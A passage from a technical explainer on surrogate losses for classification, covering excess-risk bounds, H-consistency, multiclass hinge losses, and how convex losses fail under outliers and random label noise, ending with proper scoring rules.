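ψ(excess error at x) ≤ excess surrogate risk at x.

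Averaging both sides over the inputs gives the total excess surrogate risk on the right. On the left it gives the average of ψ, whereas the guarantee needs ψ of the average. Jensen's inequality closes this gap, because a convex function's value at an average never exceeds the average of its values. The function ψ is convex because each fixed score has a conditional risk that is linear in η. The lowest of many straight lines is a concave curve, and subtracting a concave curve from a constant gives a convex one. The result is

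ψ(excess error) ≤ excess surrogate risk.

Jensen's inequality can make the bound loose. If ψ(θ) = θ² and the excess error is 0.4 on half the inputs and zero on the rest, the average of ψ is 0.08 but ψ of the average is 0.04. If the surrogate is not convex, ψ may not be convex either, and Bartlett and colleagues then use the largest convex function that lies below ψ.

The table lists ψ for several losses. The truncated squared loss is (1 − m)² up to a margin of 1 and zero beyond it. The last column gives the largest excess error that the bound allows when the excess surrogate risk is 0.02.

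| Loss | Lowest conditional risk C*(η) | ψ(θ) | Excess error allowed at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 2·min(η, 1 − η) | θ | 0.02 |
| Sampled 0-1 | min(η, 1 − η) | θ/2 | 0.04 |
| Squared, truncated or not | 4η(1 − η) | θ² | 0.14 |
| Exponential | 2√(η(1 − η)) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.20 |
| Logistic (log-loss) | −η·log η − (1 − η)·log(1 − η) | ((1+θ)/2)·log(1+θ) + ((1−θ)/2)·log(1−θ) | 0.20 |

For log-loss, ψ(θ) is at least θ²/2, so the excess error is at most √(2 × excess log-loss). Lowering this bound from 0.2 to 0.02 requires reducing the excess log-loss from 0.02 to 0.0002, a factor of 100.

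Bartlett and colleagues show that no better bound of this form holds for all distributions, so the square root is not a weakness of the proof. To see why, suppose η = 0.6 at every input and a model gives the label +1 a probability of 0.499. The model always predicts −1 and is wrong 60% of the time, against 40% for the Bayes classifier. Its log-loss is about 0.693 and the lowest possible is 0.673, so an excess log-loss of only 0.02 accompanies an excess error of 0.2. Under the hinge loss, a score just below zero has a risk of about 1 and the lowest possible is 0.8, so the excess is 0.2, the same as the excess error. The excess log-loss is small because 0.499 is not far from 0.6 as a forecast, but the excess error is large because 0.499 is below one half and 0.6 is above it.

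### When few inputs are close to a tie

In that example every input was close to a tie. Suppose instead that η is never between 0.2 and 0.8. Every wrong prediction then has θ of at least 0.6, and ψ(0.6) is 0.193 for log-loss. Because ψ(θ)/θ grows with θ, the excess log-loss is at least 0.193/0.6 = 0.32 times the excess error. The excess error is therefore at most 3.1 times the excess log-loss, so an excess log-loss of 0.02 limits it to about 0.06 instead of 0.2.

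Few real problems have such a clean gap. Mammen and Tsybakov introduced a gentler condition, which limits how many inputs lie close to a tie:

P(0 < |η(x) − 1/2| ≤ ε) ≤ c·ε^β for every ε > 0.

A larger β means fewer such inputs. Bartlett and colleagues convert β into a noise exponent α = β/(1 + β), which runs from 0 (no restriction) to 1 (a clean gap). For log-loss, exponential loss and squared loss their bound then becomes

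excess error ≤ constant × (excess surrogate risk)^(1/(2 − α)).

With α = 0 the bound is the square root again. If the values of η are spread evenly around one half, then β = 1, α = 1/2 and the power is 2/3. With α = 1 the bound is linear. The proof treats inputs near a tie separately. Each mistake there adds little excess error, and the condition limits the number of such mistakes. On the remaining inputs, ψ is at least proportional to θ. The improvement requires no change in training, so nobody has to know α to benefit from it.

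The noise condition also affects the comparison between curved losses, such as log-loss, and flat ones, such as the hinge. Bartlett and colleagues show that, with n training examples and a small convex class of classifiers, a curved surrogate can bring the surrogate risk to within about 1/n of the best in the class. For a nearly flat loss, their analysis gives about 1/√n. Ignoring the limits of the class itself, the curved loss's excess error after taking the square root is about 1/√n, no better than the flat loss reaches directly. With a clean gap, the square root doesn't apply, and the curved loss's excess error is about 1/n.

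Simulations agreed with the predicted effect of curvature. Bartlett and colleagues trained on up to n = 10,000 examples with ten features, using losses of adjustable curvature. For two fairly curved losses, the excess surrogate risk fell in proportion to 1/n, as predicted, once n was large enough. For a flatter loss, the predicted rate was n to the power −0.7, and the results matched it less closely.

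### Very rich classes of classifier

Surrogates have a second, statistical advantage, which would remain even with unlimited computing power. AdaBoost builds a classifier from a weighted sum of simple ones, and the class of all such sums may be able to fit any labels on samples of any size (its VC dimension is then infinite). A classifier from such a class may make no training errors and still do badly on new data, so minimising the number of training errors gives no general guarantee about the error rate there.

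Minimising a surrogate can give a guarantee about the error rate, because the surrogate depends on the size of the scores. Suppose the absolute values of the weights in the sum can add up to at most B. Dividing every weight by 1,000 leaves all the predicted labels unchanged, so this limit has no effect on the 0-1 loss. But smaller weights mean smaller margins, which bring the surrogate loss close to φ(0). A low surrogate loss needs large margins on most examples, and sums with limited weights cannot produce those for arbitrary labels on a large sample.

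Bartlett and colleagues show that, for this class, the gap between the surrogate risk and the lowest surrogate risk in the class shrinks at least as fast as n^(−(V + 2)/(2V + 2)). Here V is the VC dimension of the simple classifiers, the largest number of points they can label in every possible way. The rate is n^(−0.75) for V = 1 and close to n^(−0.5) for large V. Raising B brings the best classifier in the class closer to the Bayes classifier but increases the constants in the bound.

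### Must a smooth loss have a square-root rate?

The square root comes from curvature at zero. For an input with η = (1 + θ)/2, the conditional risk near s = 0 is approximately

φ(0) + θ·φ′(0)·s + ½·φ″(0)·s².

This parabola has its minimum at s = −θ·φ′(0)/φ″(0), where it lies θ²·φ′(0)²/(2φ″(0)) below φ(0). For small θ, that amount is ψ(θ). The formula gives θ²/2 for the logistic and exponential losses and θ² for the squared loss, as in the table.

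Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, made this argument rigorous. They showed that if a convex loss has a continuous second derivative, and has negative slope and positive curvature at zero, then ψ(θ) lies between two constant multiples of θ² when θ is small, so the square root is the exact rate. Frongillo and Waggoner (2021) had shown, under stronger conditions, that the rate is no better than a square root. They had also shown that consistent piecewise-linear convex losses, such as the hinge, have a linear bound.

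These results suggested a trade-off: the hinge loss has the better bound, but its kink slows down gradient methods, which work best on smooth losses, whose slope changes at a limited rate. In *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses*, Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025) cite several earlier papers that suggested no convex loss could be smooth and also have a linear bound, then construct a convex loss with both properties. A smooth loss can have a constant slope around zero, and therefore zero curvature there, so the theorem of Mao and colleagues doesn't apply to it.

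The construction, which they call a convolutional Fenchel–Young loss, starts from the entropy function that generates log-loss and builds the lowest achievable target risk into it. For two labels and the 0-1 loss as target, the result is

φ(m) = log(1 + exp(1 − m)) if m > 1,

φ(m) = log 2 + (1 − m)/2 if −1 ≤ m ≤ 1,

φ(m) = 1 + log(1 + exp(−1 − m)) if m < −1.

This loss is the logistic curve cut at zero, with the two halves moved apart and joined by a straight line of slope −1/2, the slope of the logistic loss at zero. The straight part adds θ/2 to the logistic loss's ψ(θ), so the excess error is at most twice the excess surrogate risk. The true probability can still be recovered from the best score, although earlier work had conjectured that this was incompatible with a linear bound.

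In *Linear-Core Surrogates*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) build losses of the same shape from any smooth convex base loss with a suitable slope at zero. They scale the straight part to a slope of −1, which lowers the bound to that of the hinge loss, so the excess error is at most the excess surrogate risk. With the logistic loss as the base, their loss is twice the loss above.

To illustrate the rates, Mohri and Zhong calculated both excesses exactly for η = 1/2 + δ, with δ from 0.0001 to 0.1. The excess error was proportional to the excess linear-core risk and to the square root of the excess log-loss. The straight part has to be reasonably wide. If it runs from −τ to τ, the bound on the excess error becomes the excess surrogate risk divided by τ. With τ = 0.00001, the results were indistinguishable from those of the logistic loss. (The paper's introduction attributes the logistic loss's slow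 rate to vanishing curvature at zero, but its later discussion correctly attributes the rate to curvature that does not vanish.)

The benefit is clearest when computing time is the main constraint. After T steps, standard gradient methods guarantee an excess surrogate risk of order 1/T on a smooth convex loss and 1/√T on the hinge loss. Converting these bounds with each loss's ψ gives the following orders of magnitude.

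| Loss | Excess surrogate risk after T steps | Guaranteed excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1/√T | 1/√T |
| Logistic | 1/T | 1/√T |
| Linear-core | 1/T | 1/T |

The advantage is less certain when the amount of data is the limiting factor. Cao and colleagues note that a smooth loss with a linear bound cannot be strongly convex, meaning its curvature cannot stay above a fixed positive level everywhere. Bartlett and colleagues relied on that kind of curvature to prove the 1/n rate for small classes.

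### What changes when the class is restricted

All the bounds so far compare a classifier with the best function of any kind, but training searches a restricted class, such as halfspaces or networks of a fixed size. Even the best member of that class may have a large excess surrogate risk, in which case the ψ bound is of little use. It would be more useful to compare the classifier with the best in its class.

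H-consistency bounds, named after the usual symbol H for the class, are meant to do this. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, traces the idea to work by Long and Servedio in 2013, who argued that consistency over all functions can be the wrong criterion for a restricted class. In the form that Mao and colleagues use, the bound is

(error rate − best in class) + G₀₁ ≤ Γ((surrogate risk − best in class) + G_φ),

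where Γ is a non-decreasing function, the inverse of ψ in the simplest cases. G₀₁ and G_φ are the minimizability gaps for the 0-1 loss and the surrogate.

The minimizability gap is the difference between two risks. The first is the lowest risk achievable by using a single classifier from the class for all inputs. The second is the average conditional risk when the best classifier in the class is chosen separately for each input. The second is never higher than the first, and the gap measures how much risk is added by requiring all inputs to share one classifier.

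An example with limited scores shows what the H-consistency bound adds. Let η = 0.95 at every input, and let the class contain only scores between −1 and 1. The best score for log-loss is 1, which gives the label +1 a probability of 0.73 and a log-loss of 0.363. Without the limit on scores, the lowest possible log-loss would be 0.199. For this excess of 0.165, the ψ bound allows an excess error of up to 0.56, although the classifier predicts +1 everywhere and makes no avoidable mistakes. Within the class, the same score is best at every input, so both gaps are zero and the H-consistency bound correctly gives an excess error of zero.

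The gap matters when inputs that need different predictions must share a score. Suppose two equally common inputs have η = 0.9 and η = 0.2, and every classifier in the class must give both the same score, which can take any value. The best shared probability is 0.55, with a log-loss of 0.688. Separate scores would reach 0.413, so the gap is 0.275. For the 0-1 loss, the best shared prediction is +1, with an error rate of 45%. Separate predictions would reach 15%, so the gap is 0.30. The classifier with the lowest log-loss in the class also has the lowest error rate in the class, but the bound guarantees only that its error rate is within 0.41 of the lowest.

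If the class can produce every score at each single input, the H-consistency bound is the ψ bound in another form, because the gap plus the distance from the best in the class equals the excess risk over all functions. Mohri and Zhong describe their linear H-consistency bounds as strictly stronger than those of Cao and colleagues, but their theorems assume such a class, so the difference does not arise there. It does arise for classes with limited scores, such as the size-limited linear models and one-hidden-layer networks for which Zhong derives explicit bounds.

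Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps don't disappear as training improves. The gaps vanish if the class contains all functions, or if some member fits the distribution perfectly, a case that Mao and colleagues consider relevant to large neural networks. Otherwise, reaching the lowest surrogate risk in the class does not guarantee the lowest error rate in the class. Linear models are a well-known example.

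### More than two labels

With more than two labels, the classifier predicts the label with the highest score. Cross-entropy with softmax remains consistent because its conditional risk is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The most probable label then has the highest score.

The best-known multiclass version of the hinge loss, by Crammer and Singer, is not consistent, as Mao and colleagues recall from Zhang's work. It compares the true label's score with the highest score among the other labels:

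loss = max(0, 1 − (score of the true label − highest other score)).

Suppose three labels have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If all the scores are equal, the loss is 1 whichever label occurs. Raising the first score by a small amount d lowers the loss to 1 − d when the first label occurs and raises it to 1 + d otherwise. The expected loss becomes 0.4(1 − d) + 0.6(1 + d) = 1 + 0.2d, so scoring the most probable label above the others increases it. The same calculation applies whenever every label has a probability below one half, and the expected loss is then lowest when all the scores are equal. With two labels, one always has a probability of at least one half, so the problem does not arise.

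A hinge loss by Lee and colleagues avoids the problem. It requires the scores to sum to zero and adds up max(0, 1 + score) over the labels that did not occur. For the same probabilities, equal scores give an expected loss of 2.0. Scores of 2, −1 and −1 lower it to 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, while giving the 2 to the second label instead raises it to 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. The minimum therefore gives the highest score to the most probable label.

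Ávila Pires and Szepesvári extended the bounds that convert surrogate risk into error rate to many multiclass losses, by reducing each loss to a calculation like the two-label case. Their results cover the logistic loss and the one-versus-all method, which trains a separate yes-or-no scorer for each label. As in the two-label case, the bounds are tighter when noise is low.

Mao and colleagues prove that the square-root rate also holds with more than two labels, for cross-entropy and related losses based on softmax. For cross-entropy, their formula gives the same ψ for any number of labels, so an excess log-loss of 0.02 limits the excess error to about 0.2 whether there are two labels or a thousand.

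The newer losses lose some of their advantage as the number of labels grows. For K labels, Cao and colleagues' bound is K times the excess surrogate risk. This is lower than the square-root bound for log-loss only when the excess is below 2/K², which is 0.02 for ten labels and 0.000002 for a thousand. The factor K disappears if the classifier draws its label at random according to weights that the method computes. Mohri and Zhong object that the method needs a non-standard rule for turning scores into predictions, but Cao and colleagues prove that picking the highest score is enough for ordinary classification in the version based on cross-entropy.

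Mohri and Zhong state a linear bound without the factor K for a multiclass loss that sums their two-label loss over all the rival labels. The bound fails with three labels. Its proof assumes that every pair of labels can have its ideal score difference at once, but the ideal differences between the first and second labels and between the second and third do not generally sum to the ideal difference between the first and third. For example, when the labels have probabilities 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20, the lowest conditional risk for the version based on the logistic loss is about 4.2340, with the first label scored highest. If the first two labels are tied at a score 1.69 above the third, the risk is about 4.2367. Raising the second label's score slightly then gives an excess error of 0.02 with an excess surrogate risk of only about 0.0027, but the bound requires an excess surrogate risk of at least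 0.02.

This does not affect the two-label theorem. Mohri and Zhong also report 2.6% higher accuracy than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, after corrupting some of the training labels. The linear bound cannot explain that gain because there are ten labels. Their other explanation is the loss's constant slope near the decision boundary, which they expect to make training less sensitive to wrong labels.

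## When does a surrogate loss pick a bad classifier?

The guarantees for consistent surrogates assume that training can choose the score at each input separately. In a linear model, changing a weight to improve the score at one input also changes the scores at others, so the weights with the lowest surrogate risk can have a much higher error rate than other weights.

A surrogate loss can pick a bad classifier even when the Bayes classifier is linear. For log-loss, the best score at an input is log(η/(1 − η)), where η is the probability of the positive class given that input. A class of scoring functions may contain one with the right sign everywhere but none with these exact values. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) proves that for any non-negative margin loss there is a distribution on which some linear classifier is optimal, yet the weights that minimise the loss point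 almost at right angles to that classifier's weights. Collecting several labels for each input and combining them restores consistency in this setting.

### Outliers on a line

*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with a single feature, where 10% of the points are outliers and the rest lie 0.05 from the boundary.

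| Input x | Label | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | 5% |
| −0.05 | −1 | 45% |
| 0.05 | +1 | 45% |
| 1 | −1 | 5% |

Let the score be w·x. Any positive weight w is right on the 90% of points near zero and wrong on the outliers, so its error rate is 10%. Any negative weight has an error rate of 90%. The average hinge losses for w = 1 and w = −1 are

w = 1: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1.055,

w = −1: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945.

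The hinge loss reaches its minimum at w = −1, so minimising it gives the classifier that is wrong 90% of the time. The outliers lie 20 times as far from zero as the other points, so a change in w moves their margins 20 times as much.

Logistic regression also fails here. At w = 0, the slope of the average loss is φ′(0) times the average of y·x, which is 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.055. The logistic loss has φ′(0) = −1/2, so the slope is +0.0275. Because the average loss is convex and rising at zero, its minimum is at a negative w, about −1.2. The same argument applies to every convex loss with a negative slope at zero, which includes all the consistent ones.

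Adding a threshold would not help. Reversing the signs of all inputs and labels leaves the data unchanged, so thresholds c and −c have the same risk. Because the risk is convex, a threshold of zero is at least as good as either. More data would not help either, because the calculation already uses the whole distribution. However small the share ν of outliers, the minimiser misclassifies all the other points if they lie closer to zero than ν/(1 − ν), which is 0.11 in this example.

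The example is compatible with consistency because the Bayes classifier is not linear. The Bayes classifier makes no errors, but its prediction changes three times along the line, and a linear classifier's prediction can change only once. The lowest hinge risk over all functions is zero, so the ψ bound for the hinge loss allows an error rate of up to 94.5%.

### Guarantees when there is a margin

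The failure requires outliers that are numerous enough, or far enough away, to outweigh the other points. Ben-David and colleagues therefore assume that all inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin, and that some linear classifier puts all but a fraction ν of them on the correct side, at least 1/B from its boundary. They show that the hinge-loss minimiser then has an error rate of at most (B + 1)ν.

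If the good classifier's weight vector has length B, every point on the correct side of the decision boundary and at least 1/B from it has a margin of at least 1, and so a hinge loss of zero. The remaining points have margins of at least −B, so their hinge losses are at most B + 1. The good classifier's hinge risk is therefore at most (B + 1)ν. The minimiser's hinge risk is no higher, and its error rate can't exceed its hinge risk, so its error rate is also at most (B + 1)ν.

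The outlier example has B = 20 and ν = 0.1, so the bound is 2.1 and guarantees nothing. If only one point in a thousand were an outlier, the bound would be 2.1%.

No convex loss can improve on the hinge loss's worst-case error rate by more than a factor of two. For every convex loss, Ben-David and colleagues construct data on which the minimiser's error rate is at least the smaller of (B + 1)ν/2 and 1/2. They also derive worst cases for particular losses. The lower bounds in the last two rows of the table apply until they reach 1/8.

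| Loss | Worst-case error rate | Growth with B |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | between (B + 1)ν/2 and (B + 1)ν | linear |
| Logistic | at least (B + 1)ν/2 | similar to hinge for large B |
| Squared hinge, max(0, 1 − m)² | at least (B − 1)²ν/128 | quadratic |
| Exponential | at least (exp((B − 1)/4) − 1)ν/12.8 | exponential |

(The paper prints exp(B) in the last bound, but its own general inequality gives exp((B − 1)/4).)

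The differences matter only when the margin is small. At B = 1,000, with one bad point in 100,000, the error rate is at most 1% with the hinge loss but can reach 7.8% with the squared hinge loss. At B = 20, the quadratic bound is weaker than the general one because of its constant, 128.

Ben-David and colleagues argue that the hinge loss keeps its better worst-case guarantee when there are many features relative to the number of examples n, though they concede that the comparison needs more care when there are few. Learning is faster with curved losses such as the squared loss, which might compensate for a worse guarantee, but with many features the estimation error is of order B²/n for both the squared loss and the hinge loss.

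### Logistic regression on spread-out inputs

The outlier example puts all the data on four points. *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss* (Ji, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) studies inputs that are spread out more evenly, with no very dense spots, no empty region around the centre and few points far away. Earlier work had shown that logistic regression's error rate on such inputs is at most of order √OPT, up to logarithmic factors, where OPT is the error rate of the best halfspace through the origin. Ji and colleagues prove that the error rate can be as high as order √OPT.

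In the example, points lie in the plane and the correct label is the sign of the first coordinate, so the best boundary is vertical. Most of the points are spread evenly over a disc. A fraction OPT of the points are mislabelled and sit in two small squares away from the boundary. Extra points fill two strips of width √OPT along the boundary, one on the right of its upper half and one on the left of its lower half.

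Without the mislabelled points, longer weight vectors would always give a lower log-loss. The mislabelled points add about r·OPT to the loss, where r is the length of the weight vector. Correctly classified points add about 1/r, because only those within about 1/r of the boundary have a noticeable loss. The sum is lowest when r is about 1/√OPT. At that length, the points in the strips still have a noticeable loss, and tilting the boundary away from both strips reduces it. The minimiser is tilted by at least order √OPT, so it misclassifies a similar fraction of the disc.

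The proof gives an error rate of at least √OPT/(60π), or about √OPT/188. If OPT is one in 100 million, this is 53 times OPT. If OPT is one in 10,000, the bound is lower than OPT and therefore trivial. The theorem shows how the error scales as OPT becomes very small, but it doesn't show that logistic regression performs badly at ordinary noise levels.

If the density of inputs at a fixed distance from the centre also changes only gradually with direction, the logistic minimiser's error rate is at most a constant times OPT for bounded inputs. For unbounded inputs with light tails, the bound has additional logarithmic factors. The example violates this condition because its strips and squares have sharp edges.

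Ji and colleagues also give a fix that doesn't need the condition. After logistic regression, they minimise a second convex loss, max(0, −m), which is zero for every correct prediction, so correctly classified points in the strips have no influence. This loss is also zero when all the weights are zero, so they only allow weight vectors that extend at least one unit in the direction found by logistic regression. The resulting error rate is of order OPT for bounded inputs and OPT·log(1/OPT) for light-tailed inputs, plus a term ε that shrinks with more data.

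A similar square root appears when the aim is to estimate an average outcome instead of predicting a label. *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (2026) constructs a class of two functions, both with values between 1/4 and 3/4. One has an average absolute error of ε, but the other has a lower log-loss even though its error is of order √ε.

### A limit for all convex losses

Smooth inputs and a well-chosen convex loss don't completely remove the problem. In *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020) take Gaussian inputs, flip the labels far from the origin, and prove that the minimiser of any convex loss that falls with the margin has an error rate of at least order OPT·√log(1/OPT). The bound holds on the same distribution for every such loss, so switching to another one doesn't avoid it.

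The penalty grows when more inputs lie far from the centre. The last column of the table shows its size at OPT = 0.0001, ignoring constant factors.

| Inputs | Lowest error rate guaranteed by any convex loss | Multiple of OPT |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | order OPT·√log(1/OPT) | 3 |
| Log-concave (tails up to exponential) | order OPT·log(1/OPT) | 9 |
| Heavy-tailed, s > 2 | order OPT^(1 − 1/s) | 22 for s = 3 |

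The sigmoid loss, a smoothed 0-1 loss, has no such penalty. Diakonikolas and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector at 1 and minimise the average of 1/(1 + exp(m/σ)) by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a few random examples. For all three kinds of input, the resulting classifier's error rate is at most a constant times OPT, plus ε.

Gradient descent on a sigmoid loss can get stuck in a poor local minimum, as in the example of seven points on a line. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that spread-out inputs prevent this: wherever the gradient is close to zero, the boundary is within a small angle of an optimal one, although the predictions may need reversing. The sigmoid's width σ must not be too small, because a very steep sigmoid depends almost entirely on points near the current boundary, and all of those could be mislabelled.

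The suitable width depends on OPT, which is unknown, so the non-convex method has to run repeatedly with different guesses, as Ji and colleagues point out. It also needs about D/ε⁴ examples for D features, compared with about D/ε² for their two convex steps. For Gaussian inputs, where the penalty for convexity is only a slowly growing factor, the simpler convex method may be the better choice.

Convex losses have a more severe limitation when the classifier must also withstand small malicious changes to its inputs. Zhong proves that the convex losses commonly used for this purpose have no useful H-consistency bound for most classes of classifier used in practice.

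### Randomly flipped labels

In the results so far, an adversary could choose which labels were wrong. Random noise is milder because it flips every label with the same probability ρ, which is below one half. Efficient algorithms for halfspaces can handle this noise, but *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) proved that minimising a convex surrogate can fail completely under it.

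Their theorem covers smooth convex losses that never increase with the margin, have a negative slope at zero and approach zero for large margins. The logistic and exponential losses qualify. For any such loss and any ρ above zero, the proof uses four examples, each with two features and the label +1: (1, 0), (γ, 5γ) and two copies of (γ, −γ), for a suitable small γ. The weights (1, 0) classify all four correctly.

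The table shows how minimizing the logistic loss can pick a bad classifier when γ = 0.05 and 10% of labels are flipped. It compares the best weights that use only the first feature with the best weights overall, with no threshold in either case.

| Example | Copies | Score with weights (3.04, 0) | Score with weights (2.92, 3.54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 3.04 | 2.92 |
| (0.05, 0.25) | 1 | 0.15 | 1.03 |
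| (0.05, −0.05) | 2 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Average log-loss on noisy labels | | 0.564 | 0.541 |
| Error rate on clean labels | | 0% | 50% |

With clean labels, the first weight could grow without limit and give every example a large margin. When some copies of (1, 0) have flipped labels, a very large first weight increases the log-loss, so the other three examples are left with scores close to zero. Raising the second weight increases the score of (0.05, 0.25) five times as fast as it lowers the score of each copy of (0.05, −0.05). The log-loss therefore keeps falling until both of those copies are misclassified.

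The best score for an example with a 10% chance of a flipped label is log 9, or about 2.2. Giving all four examples this score would lower the log-loss to 0.325 and classify them all correctly, but no linear function without a threshold can do this. Long and Servedio give essentially this explanation of why their theorem doesn't contradict consistency. A linear model may have to trade many low-loss errors against a few high-loss ones, whereas an unrestricted model can make the loss equally low for all errors.

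van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, observe that allowing a threshold makes the four-point example trivial, because all the labels are +1. The difficulty returns if the data also include a copy of each example with the signs of the input and the label reversed. The margins stay the same, and by symmetry the best threshold is again zero.

Boosting builds its weighted sum one simple classifier at a time, but stopping it early doesn't necessarily prevent the failure. Long and Servedio rotate the four points so that the bad solution uses only one of the two simple classifiers, and boosting reaches it in the first round. They use different data to show that a fixed limit on the sum of the absolute weights doesn't help either.

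They also tested three boosting methods on 100 artificial datasets, each with 4,000 examples and 21 yes-or-no features. A majority vote of the features predicted every label correctly before they flipped 10% of the labels. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss, and 27% for MadaBoost, whose loss is linear for negative margins.

That order matches how steeply each loss rises for very negative margins. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) gives this steepness as the reason flipped labels mislead AdaBoost more than LogitBoost. The paper proposes a non-convex loss that further limits the influence of flipped labels, and reports much better results on Long and Servedio's problem. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments that favour BrownBoost, another non-convex method.

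### Losses that are unaffected by random flips

Some losses have the same minimiser with and without random flips. A loss is symmetric if φ(m) + φ(−m) equals a constant C for every margin. Its expected value under flips is then

(1 − ρ)·φ(m) + ρ·φ(−m) = (1 − 2ρ)·φ(m) + ρ·C.

If a loss φ is symmetric, meaning that φ(m) + φ(−m) is the same for every margin m, flipping labels only rescales the risk and adds a constant, so the ranking of classifiers in any class stays the same. The 0-1 loss is symmetric except at a margin of exactly zero, and the sampled 0-1 loss is symmetric too. For log-loss, the sum grows with the size of the margin, so label noise increases the penalty on confident scores.

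van Rooyen and colleagues prove that the only convex symmetric losses are straight lines. They call the loss 1 − m unhinged, because it is the hinge loss without the cut-off at zero. It falls forever as the margins grow, so training must limit the length of the weight vector. The best weights then point in the direction of the average of y·x. For the four points above, this direction is (1.15, 0.15), which classifies them all correctly at any noise level below one half.

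In an experiment on Long and Servedio's problem, van Rooyen and colleagues trained on 800 examples with 40% of the labels flipped. The average test error was 42% for the hinge loss and zero for the unhinged loss. It was 22% for t-logistic, a non-convex loss, so a loss isn't automatically robust because it is non-convex.

Robustness in this sense means only that the noise doesn't make the classifier any worse. Long and Servedio (2021) replied in *The perils of being unhinged* with separable data on which the unhinged loss misclassifies half the examples even when every label is correct. All the examples are positive. Two points far from the origin each have a quarter of the weight, and they determine the average. The other half of the weight is on a point close to the origin, which falls on the wrong side of the resulting boundary. A given increase in margin reduces the unhinged loss by the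 same amount whether or not the example is already classified correctly, so large margins on some points can compensate for errors on others.

The squared loss has the same limitation. As van Rooyen and colleagues note, randomly flipping labels only rescales its best linear weights. For the four points with γ = 0.05, those weights are about (1.13, 2.10) without noise, and they misclassify both copies of (0.05, −0.05) with or without it.

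On real data, too, the more robust loss was less accurate when the labels were clean. On one dataset in the experiments of van Rooyen and colleagues, the unhinged loss had an error rate of 19% both with clean labels and with a fifth of them flipped, while the hinge loss rose from 5% to 21%. Long and Servedio acknowledge that the unhinged loss has been reasonably accurate on natural data, which they attribute to its similarity to naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier that often works well.

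Strong L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared length of the weight vector, can also give ordinary losses this robustness. It keeps the scores near zero, where any smooth loss is almost a straight line, so the solution approaches that of the unhinged loss and shares its weaknesses.

### How much do richer models help?

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, attribute Long and Servedio's result to the linear model. They built a boosting algorithm that can train several kinds of model with the same convex losses. On the noisy four-point data, linear models fell to 50% accuracy once γ was small enough. Decision trees, which split the inputs into groups and make a separate prediction for each, found the correct probability at every noise level tested. So did nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar training examples. A tree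 needs no split here, because the correct probability is 1 − ρ for all four points.

The abstract of the later version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023), states that "Losses or algorithms are neither to blame". That goes too far, since a linear model trained with the unhinged loss classifies the same points correctly. The failure comes from the combination of model and loss, and the 2022 version warns against blaming the model alone. Mansour and colleagues also accept that people who want a linear model because it is simple and easy to interpret may have to change the loss and even give up convexity.

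If a model can represent any function, randomly flipping labels with probability ρ < 1/2 does not change the best classifier. The flips turn the true probability η into (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ, which is on the same side of one half. Van Rooyen and colleagues conclude that every consistent loss is then robust, but needs more data. At ρ = 0.4, the probability's distance from one half shrinks to a fifth of its original size. For the square-root bound for log-loss to give the same guarantee on the clean error rate, the excess log-loss must be 25 times smaller.

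This argument holds only if label flips are equally likely everywhere. If 60% of the positive cases in some region carry a negative label, the more probable observed label there is wrong, and a richer model will learn it. In the outlier example, a tree with three splits classifies all the points as labelled, which is ideal if the outliers are genuine. If they are labelling errors, the tree reproduces every one, and the linear classifier with w = 1 is better.

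Neural networks are much richer than linear models, but no proof yet shows that networks of practical size avoid these failures. Ji and colleagues report that gradient descent on a two-layer network of any width provably reaches an error rate of order √OPT, up to logarithmic factors, where OPT is still the error rate of the best linear classifier. A wide enough network can reach the lowest possible error rate, but the proof may require exponentially large width. They leave open whether a network of reasonable width always gets within a constant factor of OPT. Researchers are still adapting symmetric losses to networks trained on noisy labels, as in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026).

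## Why does log-loss reward honest probabilities when the 0-1 loss does not?

The expected log-loss is lowest only when a model reports the true probability. The 0-1 loss depends only on which side of 0.5 the report falls, so when the true probability is 0.9, reporting 0.51 gives the same expected loss as reporting 0.9.

Suppose a case is positive with true probability η and the model reports q. The expected loss is

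R(η, q) = η × (loss if the label is +1) + (1 − η) × (loss if the label is −1).

A loss is proper if, for every η, the report q = η minimises the expected loss, and strictly proper if no other report does. Statisticians call such losses proper scoring rules. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. Many authors define these rules as rewards to be maximised, which only reverses the sign.

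### Why log-loss is strictly proper

For log-loss, R(η, q) = −η·log q − (1 − η)·log(1 − q). Subtracting the expected loss of the honest report gives the cost of a false one:

R(η, q) − R(η, η) = η·log(η/q) + (1 − η)·log((1 − η)/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To show that it is never negative, we use the fact that log u ≤ u − 1 for every positive u, with equality only at u = 1. Applying this to u = q/η and to u = (1 − q)/(1 − η) gives

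η·log(q/η) + (1 − η)·log((1 − q)/(1 − η)) ≤ (q − η) + (η − q) = 0.

The left side is the negative of the divergence, so the divergence is at least zero, and it is zero only when q = η. The same proof works for more than two labels, with one term for each label.

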